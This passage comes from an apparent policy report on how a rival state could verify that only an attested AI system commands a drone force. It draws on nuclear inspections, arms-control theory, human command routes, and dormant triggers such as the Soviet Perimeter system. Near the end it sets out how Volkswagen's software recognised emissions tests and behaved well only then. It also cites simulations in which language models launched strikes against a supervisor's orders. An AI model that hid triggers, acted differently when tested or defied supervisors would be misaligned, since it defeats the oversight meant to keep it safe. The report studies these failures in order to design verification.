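As in the flight tests, a small group of drones could easily escape detection. State B could probably tolerate a single altered drone armed with ordinary missiles, but not one carrying a nuclear weapon.

The right-hand column also assumes that each inspection succeeds or fails independently. If State A has hidden the receiver the same way in every drone, for example inside a chip that the inspectors' equipment can't examine, the inspectors will miss it every time. Inspecting more drones would then make no difference, and State B would do better to inspect five drones by five different methods than 60 by the same one.

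State A must also present the chosen drones quickly, because with a week's notice it could remove the extra receivers from all 60. If State A managed to copy the attested system's key, all 1,000 drones would pass, because none would need to be altered.

Finally, State B picks its sample from a list that State A wrote, so no sample can include a drone that State A omitted.

### What Iraq left off its list

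Nuclear inspections in Iraq showed the weakness of relying on such lists. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year to check the facilities Iraq had declared. Those facilities took up not much more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by one of the agency's chief inspectors. The inspectors concentrated on declared material and did not look for undeclared material elsewhere in the country.

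After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its material and equipment for nuclear weapons. On 18 April 1991, Iraq denied having any material that could be used in them. Nine days later it admitted having some nuclear material and facilities that the IAEA hadn't known about.

Inspectors who arrived in May found stripped buildings and burned records. At a site called Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, they noticed an electricity supply far too large for one. Soon after they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. These were magnets for enriching uranium, the process that makes it usable in a bomb.

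The next team followed the magnets to a military camp, where guards kept it out for three days while the equipment disappeared. The team tracked the equipment to another camp and arrived without warning. While guards argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Other inspectors caught up with the convoy and photographed nearly 100 heavy vehicles full of equipment.

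On 7 July, Iraq declared three methods of enrichment and nearly 400 tonnes of previously unreported uranium. Iraq didn't acknowledge any weapons research until October, after inspectors had seized documents from two buildings in Baghdad and refused for days, in a car park, to give them up. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, counts 30 sites of nuclear activity in Iraq, which had declared only one. According to FAS, an American organisation that tracks weapons programmes, Iraq consistently admitted little about its activities until inspections exposed them.

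Much of the evidence that exposed Iraq was physically large. Undeclared drones are much easier to hide than an enrichment plant, but they would leave some comparable traces because they need factories, hangars and flight tests. A spare computer would leave almost no such traces. The inspectors in Iraq also had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, and State A would be unlikely to grant State B similar powers.

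### Checking for completeness

The IAEA changed its approach after these discoveries. Between 1991 and 1993, its governing board confirmed that the agency had to verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. According to PNNL, an American national laboratory, the discoveries and discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium figures helped convince the agency that its existing reporting rules and access were not enough to detect undeclared activities. Its reforms led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can sign to give inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA also began to assess each country as a whole instead of one facility at a time.

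For states with this protocol in force, the agency can reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". Otherwise it can usually vouch only for the declared material. In 2024, the IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both the protocol and a comprehensive inspection agreement. The EU (2026) told the agency's board in June that, for 2025, 75 states had the conclusion and 63 were still under evaluation. So the IAEA has not yet reached the broader conclusion for almost half of the states that have accepted its strongest inspections.

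The agency can also lose the ability to reach a conclusion. It again could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some of the country's declared material, although they found nothing suspicious. In Iran, the agency could draw no conclusion about material previously declared at several facilities.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well nuclear inspections have worked. The early inspections repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although in every case someone discovered the weapons programme, or the state abandoned it, before it produced a weapon. The stronger inspections that followed have had no known major failure, which is encouraging, but a state that had fooled them completely wouldn't appear in the record. The inspections also focus on uranium and plutonium, which are rare,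 radioactive and hard to produce, whereas drones and command computers contain nothing similar.

Harack and colleagues describe how a scarce ingredient can help show that State A's declaration is complete. If State B knows how much of the ingredient State A has, each declared use it verifies leaves less for undeclared ones. Suppose every drone needed a special engine that only one factory in the world could make. If the factory had sold State A 1,040 engines and State B had verified 1,000 declared drones, State A could have at most 40 undeclared drones. Small drones mostly use motors, batteries and cameras that are also sold for civilian use, so State B would probably get a much looser limit, if any.

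Another approach is to put a unique, tamper-resistant tag on every declared drone. State B would then need to see only one untagged drone, anywhere in the country, to know that the declaration was false, though it would still have to look in the right place to find one.

### Two other hidden programmes

The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them. Defectors eventually exposed the programme. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) attributes the treaty's failure to its reliance on states to report on themselves, since it has no formal process for inspections. The case is therefore little evidence of how well inspections would have worked, but it shows that a state may sign a ban and break it on a large scale. It also suggests that people who know about a secret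 programme can reveal it when nothing else does. State B could hope that someone would reveal undeclared drones in the same way, because they need a sizeable workforce.

South Africa is a more hopeful example. It secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and disclosed the programme in 1993. Inspectors compared the operating records of its enrichment plant with the uranium it had declared, and found no evidence that any was missing. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations with an inspector who took part, treats South Africa, Iraq and North Korea as cases that shaped modern inspections.

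South Africa's government opened its records and sites to convince others that it had given up its nuclear weapons. An honest State A could do the same with its drone factories. The records would be most convincing if they were old, detailed and consistent with outside evidence such as suppliers' invoices, because State A would have had to start forging them long before it had any reason to. A second copy of an AI program, however, leaves no production record to check.

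### When there was nothing to find

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely to end its weapons programmes, but Iraq had no nuclear, biological or chemical weapons by then. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) concludes from later investigations that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme before 1991 and concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years afterwards. Inspectors learned about the remaining secrets only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. American intelligence agencies therefore thought a lack of direct evidence was what they should expect from a country so skilled at concealment. Coe and Vaynman report that the agencies' conclusion about Iraq in 2002 rested almost entirely on this presumption. If State B reasons about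 State A in the same way, no search can reassure it, however thorough. How far a clean search should reassure it is a separate question.

Iraq also obstructed the most intrusive inspections when it had nothing left to hide. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam's fear that the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, but an innocent government with dangerous enemies had reason to do the same.

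### The trade-off between transparency and security

Proving that no second system can reach its drones could put State A in similar danger, because it might have to show State B every ground station, relay, antenna and cable in its command network, including the backups. State B could then work out what to bomb or jam so that no order to retaliate reached the drones. In the earlier deterrence example, State B attacked only if it thought retaliation was more than 80% likely to fail. A detailed enough map of the network could raise that estimate above 80% even if State A had no hidden stop path.

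Coe and Vaynman argue that this conflict is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while its rival watches. In each period, the attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the rival detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to later payoffs, a deal can deter cheating only if

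[λ + τ(1 − λ)] S ≥ λG − k

S is the total value that the deal adds for both sides, so it is the most the rival could offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the cheat is after arming successfully than after being caught and punished. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it. That chance includes λ because the rival finds out once the arming succeeds. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

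If S = 10, G = 50, k = 1 and λ = 0.1, the condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 4, so State B must detect at least a third of failed attempts. If the new weapons were twice as valuable (G = 100), it would have to detect 89%. If G stayed at 50 but λ rose to 0.15, it would have to detect 59%. A second copy of an AI is quick to install, so λ would be high and State B would need to watch very closely.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement. The more the rival learns, the better its prospects in a war, and beyond some level of openness it would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no amount of inspection will satisfy both sides.

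The severity of the conflict depends on which other secrets are "colocated" with the thing under inspection. A command network is close to the worst case, since it may also carry orders to other forces and reports from spies. It also looks much like a civilian network. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine how the overlap between civilian and military technology affects such agreements. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, illustrates their argument with missile silos, which are large, fixed and distinctive, and fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. State A's command computers are more like the fermenters.

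Coe and Vaynman test their theory on Iraq, the competition between the great powers in the 1920s and 1930s, and the Cold War. In the 1920s and 1930s, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept limits on Germany without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered large warships, which each country's own spies could count. Earlier scholars mostly blamed domestic politics for failures to reach arms agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents of a treaty are hard to satisfy mainly because governments won't allow the inspections that would satisfy them.

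In February 2026, after attacks on Iran and threats of more, its government made the security argument openly. It told the IAEA that normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations" (IAEA, 2026). Iran's record gives other countries grounds to suspect additional motives, but outsiders can't easily separate those from its security concerns.

### Can inspections reveal less?

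Harack and colleagues think that the trade-off can often be reduced. A check would avoid it entirely if it revealed only compliance, or only what the rival's spies already knew. One of their ideas is to attach monitoring hardware to computers while preventing anyone from locating the computers accurately. State A could use this for its backups, running the attested AI on several machines and letting State B attest each one without learning where it was. State A would then have less reason to keep an undisclosed spare.

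Similarly, State A could bring the 60 randomly chosen drones to a neutral airfield, so that inspectors wouldn't see its bases. Neither arrangement would reveal machines or drones that State A hadn't declared. Harack and colleagues themselves consider AI-enabled weapons one of the hardest subjects for an agreement. They rate detailed regulation of such weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" extent today and to a "limited" extent after five years of serious effort.

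Baker points out that states have accepted alarming disclosures before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and nearly all countries have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. This shows that a list of targets need not rule out an agreement. But both superpowers had weapons that could survive an attack on the listed bases, such as missiles on submarines at sea. (A drone force that obeys one machine may have no such reserve.)

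Daley is less optimistic about technical solutions. Daley wants inspections designed to separate out information the inspectors don't need, rather than relying on them to ignore it, and to let the inspected state check what they collected and kept. Even then, a rival can combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images and purchasing records, and can analyse them again years later with better AI. A state that fears this will release less information, so its rival will be less certain and will demand more. Better tools for analysing the data can therefore make agreement harder.

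Deciding how much certainty is enough is also partly a political choice. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. The two governments also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed the inspections.

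## Human commanders and older command networks

Even an honest State A might keep the officer with the old radio set. Armed forces deliberately give their weapons several command routes, and State A would have reasons to keep some of them after putting the attested system in charge. Its laws might also forbid removing the last person who can intervene.

### Why forces have several command routes

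If a force takes orders from only one command centre, an enemy can disable it by destroying that centre or jamming its signals. Technicians need to start motors, move drones and load updates without waiting for headquarters. Most countries' laws give particular people the authority to use force and hold them responsible for it, so those people need a way to send commands to the weapons.

Military units often prepare for failures with a PACE plan, which lists a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency means of communication. Everyone in the unit knows in advance when to give up on one and try the next. A plan for State A's drones might look like this:

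| Step | Possible route | Does it add a controller? |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Satellite link from the attested system | No |
| Alternate | Ground radio relay from the attested system | No, if the drones check signatures |
| Contingency | A local commander's own ground station | Yes |
| Emergency | Instructions stored in the drone | Yes, if the drone can act on them alone |

State A can add routes for the attested system's orders without adding controllers, because the drones check the signature on every order, no matter who carries it or how. If each route fails 20% of the time, independently of the others, then using four routes instead of one cuts the time the system is out of contact from 20% to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. An enemy who attacked all four at once would make the failures less independent, so the real figure would be worse, but the extra routes can still give State A a lot of protection.

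Militaries also keep backups for the people who make decisions. The United States can direct its nuclear forces from the Pentagon, from a bunker in Pennsylvania or from the air, and its E-6B aircraft can send launch commands straight to land-based missiles if the underground crews cannot. Each command post needs its own officers as well as radios, because the officers elsewhere may be dead. State A could install copies of the attested AI instead of posting officers, but the copies would share the same flaws, so a fault that stopped one might stop them all. A cautious government would want a backup that works differently, most obviously a human commander.

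### How nuclear states prepared for the loss of their leaders

President Dwight Eisenhower faced this problem in the 1950s, when a Soviet attack might have killed him or cut his communications before he could order a response. On 22 May 1957, he authorised instructions that would let top commanders use nuclear weapons without asking him. Burr (2001), who edited the declassified documents for the National Security Archive, reports that the commanders included the heads of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic and of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers. They could act if they had no time or means to reach higher authority and the attack was large enough, such as a major assault on American forces abroad or a nuclear attack on the United States. Their authority lasted only until they could reach the president or a successor.

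Eisenhower edited the drafts himself so that no commander would acquire this power "through accident or misinformation". In June 1958 he wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that nobody else had seen them. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected a leak and feared that allies would respond by restricting American weapons on their soil or even expelling American forces.

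President Eisenhower's advance delegation of authority to use nuclear weapons stayed secret for more than 20 years. Burr traces perhaps the first published reference to 1983. The first documents to prove it appeared in 1998, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), and the main instructions were released in 2001 with parts still missing. In the orders to Strategic Air Command, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, censors removed the words that come after the mention of a nuclear attack when the Joint Chiefs of Staff cannot be reached. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* adds that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson seem to have continued the arrangement, and that unnamed sources believed some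 of it still existed in 1998.

A Soviet inspector who took apart every American bomber in 1960 would have found no trace of these instructions. They existed on a few sheets of paper and in the crews' readiness to obey their commander. State A could keep a similar arrangement with any crew that can launch a drone by hand.

Secrecy also reduced the benefit of Eisenhower's advance authority, which made retaliation more likely but could deter only an enemy who knew or suspected that it existed. The authority plainly undermined any American promise of restraint. Apart from a mention of missiles, the instructions did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas, so the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war after a conventional defeat, on his own judgment.

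Britain's arrangement is public in outline. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. Possible orders are said to include retaliating, holding fire, and leaving the choice to the commander. (The Soviet Union dealt with the same danger partly through Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders after an attack on its leaders.)

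A rival therefore knows who would decide but not the instructions in the letter, much as in Koçkesen and Ok's bargaining game. This may not matter much for deterrence, since a rival with the payoffs used earlier would attack only if it thought an order to hold fire was more than 80% likely. A rival also learns little about peacetime from the letters. By most public accounts, British submarines have no code lock that only London can open, so preventing an unauthorised launch depends on the crew's discipline, which a foreign inspector can't measure.

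### Two keys, and weapons in someone else's country

From 1959 to 1963, Britain's Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles in eastern England. The British and American governments had agreed in 1958 that launching them would be a joint decision. A British officer held the key that started the launch, and an American officer held the key that armed the warhead. In principle, either government could block a nuclear strike with the missiles, but neither could carry one out alone.

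People have doubted ever since whether each key was necessary. A key switch only closes an electrical circuit, which a technician with tools and enough time can usually close some other way. Britain and the United States were allies and both had staff at every site, so each could at least have seen the other's technicians at work. The Soviet Union could see the missiles but could not check the keys. State B would be in the same position as the Soviet Union unless it kept people at State A's bases.

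Ukraine had the opposite problem after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. About 1,900 strategic warheads were on its territory, but Moscow kept the launch authority and the codes. Under an agreement that month, the Russian president was to decide on any use with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The agreement could not physically prevent a launch without that consent, so Kyiv sought a technical means of blocking one, and some Ukrainians wanted to take full control of the weapons.

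On the day Ukraine became independent, outsiders could be fairly sure that it was unable to launch the missiles. They were much less sure how long that would last, because Ukraine had the missiles, many of the people who maintained them, and part of the industry that had built them. Estimates of how long it would need to establish its own control varied widely. A Ukrainian device for blocking launches would also have been hard to verify, because the only full test was a real launch order from Moscow.

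Russia, Ukraine and the United States agreed in January 1994 that the Soviet nuclear warheads in Ukraine would go to Russia, and the last ones left in June 1996. Removing the warheads solved the problem without anyone proving who controlled them, and it no longer mattered how long Ukraine would need to gain operational control. State A can't send its drones away if it also wants them to deter State B.

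### AI and human command in 2026

No country is known to have put a force under the sole command of an AI. The United States was still reorganising its human chain of command for drones at the end of 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a plan to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, with an initial capability by October 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, explains that a Senate committee had proposed a similar command that would prepare drone forces but employ them through the existing regional and other commands. Under that model, at least two headquarters would have lawful ways of reaching a drone.

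Some weapons already have more autonomy than their owners use. Anduril, an American arms company, makes the Altius drone, which can find and track targets by itself. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, reports that Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The article adds that only doctrine and policy keep some weapons capable of fully autonomous operation under human control. The computer inside such a weapon may already be a controller in this report's sense, depending on whether the machine itself prevents attacks without the operator's consent or only the rules forbid them, and the two cases look the same from outside.

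The Pentagon has made this harder to judge. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that it has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through its review of autonomous systems.

### What the rules on human control require

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching a system's functions on and off. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the limits its operators intended, it must stop or get more input from them.

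An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The article places the important human judgment before deployment, when someone authorises the use of force. State A could use this reading to argue that its leaders exercise that judgment when they approve the published rules and put the attested system in charge, and that afterwards they need only a way to switch it off. So a force that no human could order to fire might comply with the directive, as long as a human could stop it.

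Later American texts are more restrictive. In June 2026, President Donald Trump's order, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), called for a new version of the directive within 90 days, but none appears to have been public by early December. The order defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", so a program cannot be a link in it. Liang reports that the Senate committee's bill, whose passage was uncertain that summer, would require a means of intervention or termination and fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control. Manual control could include firing, and the law would then require the fire path that State A has to remove. The bill would also forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

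The human-control rules may not directly cover State A's attested AI, because Directive 3000.09 regulates weapon systems and the AI is a computer in a command centre. *Defining Autonomy*, published by the American think tank CSIS, argues that the software linking sensors, decisions and weapons should itself count as a weapon system. If governments accept that, the rules will cover the attested AI directly.

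Other governments make similar demands in different words. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists several. Britain's policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's calls for clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that they wanted "meaningful human control". Commitments on nuclear weapons are firmer. Britain, France and the United States pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use them, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in November 2024. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command.

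State B might want State A to obey such rules. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country may do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their forces, since a machine pursuing military goals without compassion could be worse than a hostile general. The article cites simulations in which language models escalated conflicts and in some cases launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Those models are now old, and simulations may not predict behavior in a real war. The article also cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 dismissed a computer's report of five incoming American missiles as a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had set off the satellite warning system.

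Petrov judged whether a warning was real, but he had no missiles to fire. If he had passed the warning on, his superiors might have doubted it too. State A could give an officer the same job by letting them reject reports that State B's forces have crossed the border. That would be a stop path, but if the officer could also enter false reports of a crossing, they would have a fire path as well.

### Can a state keep human control and still prove exclusivity?

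In the simplest compromise, people can ground the drones or cancel a strike, but only the attested system can order one. State A's promise of restraint is then as reliable as the published program, provided that a commander can cancel only a whole strike, not part of one. This arrangement weakens the threat of retaliation, though usually not by enough to encourage an attack.

How much weaker depends on what happens when the human is silent. With a veto, the drones strike unless a commander stops them. With an approval rule, they strike only if a commander agrees, which could work like the Thor keys, with the drone checking two signatures. Suppose State B's attack would kill the commander or cut communications with probability 0.85, and a commander who remained in contact would want to retaliate nine times in ten. The chance that no retaliation comes is

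Veto: 0.15 × 0.1 = 1.5%

Approval: 1 − 0.15 × 0.9 = 86.5%

The second figure is above the 80% at which deterrence failed in the earlier example, even though the commander would very probably choose to retaliate. State B could cause the cancellation by attacking the person who must consent before the drones act. A rule that leaves every nuclear launch to a human decision suggests requiring approval rather than allowing a veto, so it weakens the threat most where the weapons are most destructive.

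Eisenhower's remedy was to let more people decide. If State A names five commanders in different places, each with the same 15% chance of survival, and lets the first one in contact decide, the chance that all five are lost is 0.85⁵, or 44%. Retaliation then fails about half the time, which is below the threshold. This does not affect the promise of restraint, since none of the five can fire without the attested system's signature. Unlike Eisenhower, State A would gain by announcing the arrangement.

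Some governments will insist on an override that lets a general order a strike. State A could declare the override, write it into the attested program, and publish the conditions for using it. Declaring it is honest but does little to make State A's promise of restraint credible, because the promise would still depend on the general's word. The promise would be more credible if the code let the general order a strike only after the system had recorded a border crossing. The override could then also make the threat of retaliation more credible, because the general could order a strike that the AI had wrongly failed to order. It would add little to the risk of a surprise attack, provided the general could not forge the report of a crossing.

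Records could show afterwards whether State A had respected such limits. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, designed a scheme to prove that a human controlled each attack by an uncrewed weapon:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands. The weapon separately records what it did and when.
2. Each computes a hash of its record, and the station sends its own hash to the weapon.
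3. Inspectors collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the fighting.
4. Months later they ask for the full records of some attacks and check them against the hashes.

State A would use the scheme in reverse, to show that an attack came from the attested system or from a declared use of the override. Altmann has proposed the method but not yet tested it, and he says ways of cheating need study. The proof would also come too late to protect State B from a surprise attack, though it might discourage smaller abuses State A would later have to explain.

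Another suggestion is an override that alerts the verifier. The alert is useful only if it arrives early enough for State B to respond. Suppose State B needs six hours to disperse its forces, and the drones are 100 kilometres from the border and fly at 50 metres per second. They can reach the border in 33 minutes, so the lock would have to delay the override by about five and a half hours after sending the alert. State A could also try to block the alert. To counter this, the attested system could send State B a signed message every minute confirming that nobody had used the override, and State B would treat a missing message as a warning. Ordinary network failures would then cause false alarms.

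If the AI malfunctions and a commander uses a stop path to ground the drones, alerting State B would reveal that State A could not retaliate. State A should therefore delay and report any override that can fire weapons, but let stops take effect immediately and keep them private until they are over. A stronger version, in which State B holds its own stop key, would contradict current American policy. The White House order requires that no adversary be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" the AI systems that American forces depend on.

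These arrangements don't prevent State A from keeping a hidden radio, but they do remove the innocent reasons for having one. If State A already has a lawful, declared way to deal with a malfunction or a lost command centre, an undeclared one looks much more like preparation for an attack.

### Do older networks stop mattering when forces become too fast for people?

State B may not need to worry about the officer for long, because people may no longer be able to direct forces as those forces grow faster and more numerous. A human network that exists on paper would then be useless in practice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that commanders who compare people with AI will find the AI faster and possibly cheaper, and that as AI takes over, operations become too complex for anyone to oversee properly. Liang reports that the Senate bill responds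 to the danger to human skills by having the Pentagon assess how the use of AI affects the retention of "essential warfighter skills".

The argument is reasonable for a long battle against an enemy who is shooting back, but much weaker for a surprise attack, in which the attacker chooses the time and can prepare slowly. If ten officers each need two minutes to enter a target for one drone, they can prepare 1,000 drones in 200 minutes and launch them together the next morning. The drones' own computers would do the fast work. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, was partly like this. Just Security reports that people chose the final targets at airfields deep inside Russia, while software on the drones could correct their course after they lost contact with their pilots.

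Better AI makes an officer more dangerous in one respect, because a single order accomplishes more. Anduril markets its drones as teams commanded by one human operator. An officer could also give a general instruction to a second copy of the AI, which would carry it out at full speed.

Using a stop path takes even less skill. An order to land is the same for one drone as for 1,000, and a commander who has forgotten how to fight with drones can still send it. State A's leaders could therefore still lose their nerve and back out of the threat, however much their commanders depend on the AI to fight.

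Dependence on the AI may make the promise easier for State B to accept, because a force under human direction would probably fight badly after its first strike. If that reduced State B's loss from betrayal from 20 to 5, State B could accept a 25% chance of betrayal rather than 8.7%. But State B would need evidence that the force really depended on the AI. The speed of the force's reactions in battle is poor evidence. Altmann treats reactions too fast for a human, or more separate groups of drones than operators could handle, as signs that a machine is in control. Slow reactions don't show that humans are in control, since a machine can wait, and State B would already be at war by the time it could observe fast or slow reactions.

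Peacetime evidence would be more useful. State A could scrap its old ground stations, disband the units that operated them, and stop training replacements. State B could watch much of this. An officer might still have a hidden radio, but rebuilding a staff able to run a whole war would take months or years, and the recruiting and exercises would be harder to hide.

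## Dormant controllers and supplier access inside weapons

The last step in State A's PACE plan was a set of instructions stored in the drone for use when every radio route had failed. Such a program is a fallback controller, and the condition that activates it is its trigger. A trigger can be something ordinary, such as a lost radio signal, or something obscure, such as a coded pattern in a photograph.

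### What drones do when they lose contact

Nearly all drones have a fallback controller, because a drone that loses its radio link over a town shouldn't fly on until its battery runs out. ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, lets the owner choose in advance what the drone will do if it loses the link, such as fly home or land on the spot. A drone that loses satellite navigation may hold its height, land, or work out its position by comparing camera images with a stored map.

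Some fallback controllers can carry out an attack. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the pilot's link to a drone in the last few hundred metres of its approach. Both sides have therefore fitted some attack drones with software that takes over once the pilot has picked a target on the screen. The software keeps the target in the camera's view and steers towards it, with or without a link. A more advanced program would search for a target by itself.

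| Trigger | What the fallback controller does | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Lost radio link | Flies home or lands | Movement |
| Lost satellite navigation | Holds height, lands or navigates by camera | Movement |
| Lost link after someone has chosen a target | Completes the attack | Movement and the final strike |
| Lost link before anyone has chosen a target | Searches for something that fits a stored description | Movement, aiming and firing |

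State B has to count all of these programs as controllers, even if State A has published every line of their code, because the attested system isn't in charge while they run. The definition of exclusive control needs one addition to cover them. Let C(w, f, t, g) be the set of controllers when condition g holds. Exclusive control then requires

C(w, f, t, g) = {a} for every g that could occur during T

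This includes conditions that someone brings about on purpose, for instance by jamming the radio link.

Disclosure does at least let State B estimate the danger. Suppose each of the 1,000 drones patrols for two hours a day and loses its link once in every 100 hours of flight. That makes 20 lost links a day, or 7,300 a year. If the stored program can fire, and mistakes something harmless for an invasion once in 10,000 activations, the chance of at least one unprovoked attack in a year is

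1 − 0.9999⁷³⁰⁰ ≈ 52%

One drone's mistake would do less harm than a planned surprise attack, but State B could hardly ignore a risk of that size.

State A could restrict the stored program to flying the drone home. The program then couldn't attack, but State B could prevent any retaliation if its jammers were good enough. As a compromise, the attested system could sign an order naming the target before the drone sets off, and the stored program would only complete orders it already holds. The attested system would still decide whether to strike. However, nobody could recall a drone after its link failed, and inspectors would have to examine the software that recognises the target.

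### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union designed Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, to launch its nuclear missiles after an attack had killed or cut off its leaders. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described how it worked, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a message to a special radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles, and it allows the station to act alone.
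2. Equipment at the station monitors its link to the general staff and watches for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If the link breaks and the equipment detects explosions, it composes a launch order and transmits it to command rockets up to 600 miles away.
4. The command rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and radio the missiles below to fire, without any action by local crews.

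According to the reference site Missilery.info, the Soviet government ordered Perimeter's development in August 1974. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart in what looked like an unremarkable test. Blair explains that the first was a command rocket, which sent the launch order to the second. Military Review's *System "Perimeter"* gives January 1985 as the date the system entered service, while Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, cites the Russian defence ministry's website for 1986. Blair's article appeared in the New York Times in October 1993, nearly nine years after the test. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that Perimeter existed and was still on duty.

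Experts still disagree about whether the equipment could launch the command rockets without a human decision. Blair wrote that a small team had to carry out mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) describes three officers in a bunker who were to launch the rockets. For *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of Thompson's account, the decision passes to one man with a launch button.

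Former Soviet officials also contradicted each other about whether an automatic trigger was deployed. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that General Danilevich said the Soviets had considered one but stopped work on it because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said the Soviets had deployed one, to be activated only in a crisis. Viktor Surikov told Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, that he and his staff had designed the trigger, with sensors for light, shock and radiation. Two senior officials approved the design, but Marshal Akhromeev rejected it on General Korobushin's advice, and it "was never realized". Korobushin had been the first to tell Hines that the system existed.

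These accounts all fit a system of command rockets that people could launch by hand. They differ on whether the sensors were connected to the launch equipment. An inspector could have seen the bunker, the antenna and the rockets without learning whether that connection existed. A full test would have required the general staff's message, a broken communications link and signs of nuclear explosions, all at once. State A's drones could likewise have a trigger that works only when several conditions are met together.

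### Software that recognises a test

A program can also detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. Fortune (2016) reported that Volkswagen had admitted installing software that turned off pollution controls in more than 11 million diesel vehicles. Regulators tested cars on laboratory rollers, using a fixed sequence of speeds. The software recognised the test and kept emissions within the limits, then let them rise on the road. Contag, Li and colleagues argue in *How They Did It* that regulators created the opportunity by measuring only exhaust emissions, in a test that always took the same form.

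Other software could detect a test by different signs. Fortune also repeats a German newspaper's report that a separate device in some Audis checked whether anyone had turned the steering wheel, since nobody steers a car on rollers. Audi declined to comment. After the scandal, British officials retested cars mainly to find a device that worked exactly like Volkswagen's. ICCT's *Defeat device testing in the EU* objected that a car could instead sense its satellite position, the movement of its rear wheels or the use of its climate control. Nearly all the road tests in the three programmes it reviewed took place in winter, so they couldn't distinguish software that responded to cold weather from software that had detected real driving.

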